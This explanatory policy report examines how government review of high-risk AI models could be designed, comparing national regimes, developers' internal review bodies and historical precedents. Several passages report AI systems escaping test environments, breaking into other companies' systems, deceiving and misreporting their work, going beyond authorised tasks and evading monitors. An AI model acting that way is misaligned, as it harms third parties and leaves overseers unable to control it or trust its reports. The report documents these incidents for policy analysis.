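# Government review bodies for high-risk AI models: how they could be designed

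## What government review of AI models means, and where it stands in December 2026

A government reviews an AI model when a public authority, or someone who answers to one, examines the model's dangers before or after its developer releases it. Governments have reviewed nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines this way for decades. They have barely begun to do so with AI, and the companies that build the models still do most of the examining.

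### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, so nobody can determine its dangers from its intended use. Today's frontier models will be ordinary in a year or two, so a statute with a fixed definition will eventually cover ordinary models.

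A high-risk model class is a group of models that a rule singles out for review because of what they can do, how much computing power was used to train them, or who built them. European law instead applies the term "high risk" to uses of AI. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists among these uses software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery, so even a simple CV sorter can qualify. The concern about frontier models is that one could help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen, or could escape its operators' control, whatever the developer sold it for.

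People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "review" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model can break into computer networks. An evaluation is a test in which someone sets the model to work on a simulated network and counts how often it gets in. An audit is a check on whether the company's staff tested the version it means to release and followed the written procedure, and whether the safeguards are actually in place. An outside organisation that does this is an external auditor. A review draws on both to judge whether the model may be released, and on what conditions. An internal review body is a committee, officer or team inside the developer that makes or prepares this judgement. A state review body is a public authority that can advise on a release, attach conditions to it or block it.

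### Why the developer may be the only one who can see the danger

A model is a very large file of numbers, which most frontier developers keep on servers they control. Outsiders send requests through an interface and get answers back through any filters the company has installed. The company's staff can switch off the filters, compare versions during training and read the logs, all before anyone outside knows the model exists. Developers also use new models in their own research and systems, where a model can do harm before it is released.

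The first case before the US government's AI task force involved an unreleased Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. An outsider might notice odd applications arriving, but tracing them to a test model would probably require the developer's records. That same week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Members of Congress also have no reliable way to learn of such incidents except from the companies. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that in October, Democratic committee leaders in the House of Representatives asked five companies to report instances of their AI tools taking actions the designers did not intend.

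Developers have more access to their models than outsiders do, but access does not guarantee understanding. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, said in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* that it is getting harder to tell why models do what they do. Developers are best placed to find a danger but also have the most to lose from announcing it, so a company that wants to release a product has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably.

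### Five forms of state review

The weakest form of review is notification. The developer must tell the authorities about certain events, such as training a large model or having an incident, but the authorities have no say in what the developer does. California and New York have passed laws of this type. Under them, the biggest frontier developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about any critical safety incident (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The officials still rely on the company's account of what happened.

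Under voluntary testing, government experts examine the model themselves, with the developer's agreement. They may learn far more than they would from a notification. But the developer can decline, limit what the testers see, or release the model regardless of what they find.

In a mandatory audit, the law requires the developer to let an outside organisation check its controls or its models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. But a bad audit report cannot keep a model off the market unless some authority has the power to act on it.

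That authority, a power to block, is the fourth form. An official who finds a sufficiently grave danger may stop a release, suspend a model already in use or impose conditions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce do this when faced with "an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power's practical effect depends heavily on the threshold the law sets. Critics of another draft, which Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers, thought its threshold was so high that they doubted any government would ever use the blocking power.

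A licensing regime is the strongest form of review. Release is unlawful until an authority approves it, so the developer has to make the case that the model is safe, whereas under a blocking power the state has to make the case that it is dangerous. If officials are slow, the developer has to wait under a licensing regime but can release the model under a blocking power.

This order ranks the forms by legal force, not by how much protection they provide. A well-staffed voluntary tester may catch a danger that a compulsory auditor working from a checklist misses. A country can also use several forms at once.

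### Where the United States, the EU, the UK and China stand

In the United States, federal testing of AI models is voluntary, some states impose stricter duties, and federal officials have blocked a frontier model by using a law written for another purpose. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes an executive order of 2 June and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a turn to a more cautious stance, after President Donald Trump had earlier ordered officials to end his predecessor's rules for advanced models. The reviews that followed are voluntary. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in August officials told a handful of firms they would not publish the framework for these reviews, and that people in the industry worried other firms would stay away from a process they knew too little about. Yet in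 June the Commerce Department had used export controls, which are rules about what may leave the country, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

The European Union has gone further by statute. Besides regulating high-risk uses, its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A provider whose model meets that threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The provider does not need the Commission's approval before release,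 but the Commission can intervene afterwards and, as a last resort, restrict the model or have it withdrawn.

In the United Kingdom, government review of frontier models consists almost entirely of voluntary testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers, in some cases before release. No Act of Parliament requires developers to submit their models, and the institute cannot block a release. In 2024 the government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. The institute's influence comes from its technical staff and from developers' wish to keep working with it.

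China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the filing works much like an approval, so a chatbot faces a stricter check in China than in the United States. The assessment deals largely with what the service says, above all on politically sensitive matters, and much less with whether the model has catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

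### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is currently the most important American body for government review of AI models, although it does not review models itself. Its name follows from an executive order of 29 September that requires federal officials to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times, in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), links the change to the technology's unpopularity with the public. An "SI company" in a federal document is therefore just an AI company. Some members of Congress want to ban "superintelligence" in its more usual sense of AI that exceeds human intelligence.

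Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), chairs the task force. According to Hindustan Times, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

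The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In the meantime, Michael is to build a reporting system for such events.

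At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with civilian uses and also military or harmful ones), and what the White House calls "model control and accountability". The third topic is the most relevant to review because it includes who is responsible for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

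Little in the mandate suggests a licensing requirement. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main manager of risk, and the charter asks for improvements under existing legal authority, according to Hindustan Times in *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer have criticised the arrangement, Trahan because it lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her concern is reasonable, since a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he creates one. But the charter allows the task force to be extended beyond the 120 days or its work to be transferred to a government agency, so a permanent body could grow out of it.

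At the task force's latest reported meeting, on 3 December, its members and company representatives set dates for carrying out the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge on safety controls that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

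### The new Congress

Control of Congress will have passed to the Democrats by the time the task force reports. In the elections of 3 November they won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their largest House majority in an election since 1990, as The Korea Times reported in *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The new Congress sits from 3 January 2027. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

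The Democrats' majority is large, but they cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote, and the Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach that number, according to *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (The Rio Times, 2026). Trump can then veto what passes, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Based on the November results, the Democrats are about 31 representatives and 11 senators short.

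Democrats gain control of the committees and the power to compel executives to testify. They could also attach AI provisions to the bills that Congress has to pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", particularly if there is a crisis. Some Republicans are interested too. The FRONTIER Act came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and has co-sponsors from both parties. However, Trahan, who worked on the bill with him, may go ahead with a revised version that Obernolte has not endorsed, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lawmakers have not settled whether a federal law should override state laws, and a federal review statute in 2027 looks possible but unlikely.

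Congress can draw on existing company practices and several proposals. Developers already have people who assess a model's risks and decide on its release, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and outlined a law that would include compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and a government power to block unsafe models, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers police one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works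 only because it enforces statutes and because a public agency, the SEC, supervises it.

Their reply applies to internal review bodies too. Such a body has the access and technical knowledge that a state lacks, but it works for the company whose product it judges. Can it be turned into a public institution? What would the law have to add to make its decision binding on a developer that wanted to release a model anyway?

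## How AI developers review their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written procedure for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. At all three, staff test the model for dangerous capabilities and write up the results, and executives decide. The companies differ in who can overrule those executives and in how much outsiders learn. OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to illustrate because the company published a good deal about GPT-6 Astra, a model it released on 3 September 2026.

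### From test results to a recommendation at OpenAI

The rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

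In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new form of attack given only a general goal.

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to some AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff will use, and to older models if OpenAI changes how people can use them. Staff begin with automated tests and decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since refusals would hide what it can do. OpenAI treats the results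 as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to make it perform better. If the automated results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to attack real software with the model's help.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser, and it built a working attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. *Path to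 Astra* concludes that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold.

Test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether more evidence is needed. If the model has crossed one, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The report has to cover both people misusing the model and the model acting against its instructions.

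OpenAI published some evidence of both kinds for Astra. In tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra, which helps explain why OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. To test the models' own conduct, staff gave them extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the tests are specific enough that an outsider with access could repeat them.

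After reading the reports, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions.

### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

The advisory group only gives advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and may accept risks that the group wanted to reduce. The company's leaders can decide without the group's participation, since the framework gives it no power to "filibuster". They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so a member who often objects can't be sure of reappointment.

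The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. When the board created the committee in 2024, its leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). After reviewing the company's safety processes for 90 days, the committee recommended independent governance. OpenAI adopted the recommendation, and Altman left the committee. As part of a corporate restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware under which the committee can order safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

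It is less clear how often the two bodies examine decisions before release. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the framework, every covered release already goes to the group, so "may" probably applies to the earlier stages.

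OpenAI publishes a system card for each major model, a long document that describes the tests and safeguards. The card can include unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misconduct than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The company also logs later changes to the card. In September, OpenAI (2026) recorded updates to some alignment tests and the addition of an appendix on new always-on agents built with Astra.

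However, OpenAI does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, although employees can ask for a summary. Neither of the company's posts of 1 and 3 September mentions the group, so readers cannot tell from them whether it supported the release or Altman overruled it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions worked much like OpenAI's framework, with capability thresholds that triggered specific safeguards. The third relies more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. A Risk Report describes the dangers of the company's current models and the safeguards against them, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic also publishes a system card for each major model and a roadmap of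 safety goals.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, a member of its staff, oversees the policy. Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, the officer shares the decision with the chief executive. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he monitored the risks of research he also helped to lead.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the company consults them on changes to the policy. But the trust has no vote on individual releases. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model would probably be released before they succeeded. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees'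 consent. In some circumstances, the policy also requires Anthropic to show outside experts a Risk Report with few or no redactions and let them review it publicly.

Google DeepMind uses a Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025. When a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", staff write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Google may release the model only after an internal governance body has accepted the argument. On paper, these reviewers have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the release depends on their agreement. But Google chooses the body and its members, and it has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, led by executives, reviews research and products, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder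 Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks. Google publishes model cards and some reports on its capability tests, but not the councils' deliberations.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | No, it advises the chief executive | System cards, without the group's recommendation |
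| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Reports from company leaders | Yes | System cards, but no regular account of its decisions |
| Anthropic: responsible scaling officer | The company | Test results and Risk Reports | Shares the decision with the chief executive | Risk Reports and system cards |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Risk Reports and company briefings | Only through the directors it elects | The names of those directors |
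| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Google's executives | Safety cases and test results | Yes, when Google gives them the decision | Model cards and some test reports |

### The three lines of defence

Large companies, above all banks, have long divided risk work among people with different incentives. On a trading floor, the traders are the first line of defence. They take the risks and have to keep them within limits. A separate risk department, the second line, sets the limits and watches the traders but doesn't trade. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board, because managers might suppress bad news about their own departments. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known account of this structure in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

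At an AI developer, the first line is the researchers who train a model and the product teams who release it. The second line is the group that assesses their work, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Internal auditors would then check whether staff tested the same version that the company released, and whether the advisory group saw all the results.

This third line is the hardest to find in OpenAI's framework. The advisory group recommends releases and also oversees "adherence" to the procedure, so it partly checks its own work. The framework requires outside audits of security controls and lets employees report violations. But OpenAI commits to outside tests of a model's capabilities only when it thinks a release needs them and when they are "available and feasible".

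The boundary between the first and second lines has also blurred. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left the company, and OpenAI put its safety department under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. The company's reason, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, was that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety engineers to have a say much earlier in the design and launch of models. Earlier involvement is an advantage, since an engineer who joins at the end can do little except object. The drawback is that the safety staff now answer to someone who also has research to deliver.

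### The White House Accord and the EU Code of Practice

Two public texts already use a version of this structure. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, is only two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

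- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation also assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
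- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure that the company acts on them.

In Europe, providers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 covers responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of that commitment, explains that Measure 8.1 requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight. Under Measure 8.2, providers must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, they must promote a healthy risk culture. The study finds that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries.

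| Task | Three lines of defence | White House Accord | EU Code, Measure 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the activity and control its risks | First line | Internal controls | Risk ownership |
| Monitor the people who run it | Second line | Internal team | Risk support and monitoring |
| Check independently that the system works | Third line | Internal team and external auditor | Risk assurance |
| Supervise all of this | The board, above the lines | Independent board committee | Risk oversight |

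The accord's internal team appears twice in the table because the accord gives it both second-line and third-line work. A company could therefore have the same people help design its controls and later certify that those controls work. The EU Code separates these tasks. It also says that the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not run research or product development. That rule is hard to reconcile with putting safety under a vice-president for research.

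The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard points out. None of its four layers includes a power to stop a release. The board committee has to make sure staff fix problems, but the company could release the model before they finish. The EU Code does require a provider to judge the risk acceptable before going ahead. The provider makes that judgement itself, although the Commission can intervene later.

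Legal requirements have changed what companies examine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The thresholds in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework are far higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the older one. But it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release, and under that framework the chief executive decides.

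### What internal review achieved in 2026

The best evidence for internal review comes from OpenAI's decisions between August and November. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks.) OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It released Astra in September but limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, conceding that this would also hinder some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

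These measures require money and time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen cheaper measures.

Yet OpenAI did not quite follow the sequence its framework had led readers to expect. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, and it continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. On 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. The post describes in general terms what the safeguards must achieve, but gives no measurable standard. OpenAI could reply that the duty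 to halt had not yet begun, because until then it had only suspected that Astra was Critical. That is a fair reading of the text, but it means that the company controls when the duty begins.

OpenAI's decision not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is more impressive. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

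In this case, OpenAI found a problem before release and gave up a planned product because of it. The problem was the model's behaviour, although the framework's thresholds concern capabilities. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and regulators and the public were watching the company closely after a summer of incidents. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor were ahead and it were operating without that scrutiny.

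### What internal controls failed to prevent

Most of the year's pauses came after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored all training and testing in which models could use tools. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products, which weren't active during the test, would have prevented the attack.

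This exposes a weakness in reviews that focus on release. To learn what a model can do, staff have to test a version that rarely refuses requests and has powerful tools, so the most dangerous moment may come before the advisory group has a report to read. The framework required some protections for work inside the company, but the strictest ones applied to Critical models, and models did not have to pass a check before testing comparable to the one before release. OpenAI has since introduced such a check, an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

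Stronger network isolation did not stop OpenAI's models from reaching an outside network again. On 20 September, a month after the company had described the new controls, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November post. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

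Other companies have had failures similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, as Mascellino notes. These companies had different review bodies, which suggests that the choice between an advisory group and a responsible scaling officer mattered less than the security of the tests, which all of them had overlooked.

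A developer's internal review body can detect a bad model and delay its release, at least when the company's leaders are willing to listen. People outside the company can't tell how reliably it does this, because the public hears about models that were shelved but not about warnings that executives overruled. If a released model has caused no known harm, it may have been safe, or the company may have been lucky.

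### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company's safety rules also protect the public less if the company can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and gave the board a veto, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The 2025 version abolished the "low" and "medium" levels. It also removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

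OpenAI defended these changes by arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies could deal with it. It also said the old method of scoring safeguards was flawed because staff had repeated the capability tests on the protected model instead of examining each safeguard. A company that could never change its rules would be stuck with its early mistakes. OpenAI's changes since July have mostly made its procedure stricter, with safety cases, training without live internet access, and more monitoring.

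OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to rules that are supposed to restrain him, because such changes follow the company's usual approval procedure. An advisory group makes a recommendation first, and the board can reverse his decision, but the company's framework doesn't require the board's consent in advance.

Anthropic's policy shows how a developer can weaken a rule that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic makes a serious argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence over how the technology develops. But competition was also the most likely reason to break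 the pledge, so the new version removes the protection in the situation where the public would need it most.

OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of the same kind. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Both companies thus make their caution depend partly on what others do. An internal review body cannot solve that problem because it has no authority over competitors.

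Developers already face a few outside constraints. OpenAI cannot undo its agreements with the attorneys general on its own, so the board committee's power to halt a release is more secure than the thresholds in the framework. California's law requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from a company that breaks its own rules. But the company still writes those rules, so if it lowered a threshold shortly before a release, the law would generally hold it to the new threshold.

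## Earlier cases in which internal review became law

Several professions and industries reviewed their own risky work before any law required it, and legislators later had to decide how to treat these arrangements. American medical researchers had ethics panels, and the agency that promoted nuclear power had its own safety committee. Geneticists drew up rules for their laboratories, and large banks built models to estimate their losses. Most of these arrangements began in public agencies and universities. The banks' history is the least encouraging, and it is also the closest to that of AI developers because only the banks were companies competing for profit.

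### Research ethics

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, opened a research hospital called the Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, in 1953. Doctors there both treated patients and experimented on them, so a doctor's interest in a result could conflict with the patient's welfare. NIH therefore required clinical projects at the hospital to obtain approval from a review panel, according to Fordham University's *IRB History*. The reviewers had no direct involvement or intellectual investment in the project, according to Missouri Western State University, but they were still the researcher's colleagues at NIH.

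*Preserving Public Trust* (2001), from the National Academies, recounts that few research institutions elsewhere had any such system by the 1960s, although NIH had asked them to set one up. Then a physician at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York injected live cancer cells into patients who did not know what they were receiving. The encyclopedia article *Research Policy* says this case prompted NIH's director, James Shannon, to act. In 1966 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, made review by a committee of the researcher's "institutional associates" a condition of its grants. No other country had yet required ethics committees for clinical research, according to the history *Clinical Bioethics at NIH*.

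NIH could hardly have reviewed the research itself. *The Public Health Service Guidelines Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* reports that NIH had more than 11,000 research grants in 1970 and that slightly over 30 per cent of them involved human subjects. That is more than 3,000 projects, each with its own procedures and patients. Local committees could at least question the researcher in person.

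The 1966 policy covered institutions that received grants and left out the government's own research, including the work at the Clinical Center. Since 1932, the Public Health Service had been studying about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors deceived the men about their illness and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. In 1969, a panel of doctors reviewed the study at the government's request and advised that it continue. The study ended only after the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. This form of peer review failed because the reviewers thought much as the researchers did.

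After the scandal, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent national board to regulate experiments on people. CSPO's *Health Research Policy* notes that NIH and the Food and Drug Administration strongly preferred to write their own regulations. They largely got their way. The National Research Act of 1974 kept the local committees, which became known as institutional review boards, and required them at institutions seeking research grants from the federal health department. Congress also created a temporary commission to set out the ethical principles the boards should apply.

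The health department and the Food and Drug Administration issued the modern, detailed regulations in 1981, and more than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted their core in 1991, according to UMKC's *History of Research Ethics*. A board must have at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on their own projects, and the board must keep minutes. The institution's leaders may stop a project the board has approved, but they may not go ahead with one it has rejected. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can release a model against the advice of the company's safety group.

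The government can also punish an institution whose board does poor work. After Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, federal officials briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people.

The law did much less to make the boards consistent. In 2006 the physician Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting the same low-risk study to the boards of 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The boards all worked under the same federal regulations, but 31 required a full review and 10 allowed a quicker one. One exempted the study, although it did not qualify, and another rejected it as too risky. Some boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

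Inconsistency can also let a bad project through. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, submitted an invented study of a surgical gel to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, but the third approved it, and one lenient board is enough for a researcher who can choose the reviewer.

Since 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies with several American sites to use a single review board. This spares researchers dozens of contradictory demands but doesn't ensure that the chosen board is good. Regulators mostly check whether boards follow procedure. In 2023, almost half a century after Congress made the boards compulsory, the Government Accountability Office recommended that federal officials work out how to measure whether the boards protect people.

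The rules also leave out much private research. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether this affected their moods. No federal rule required the company to ask a review board, since it was using its own money and wasn't testing a drug or medical device.

### Reactor safety

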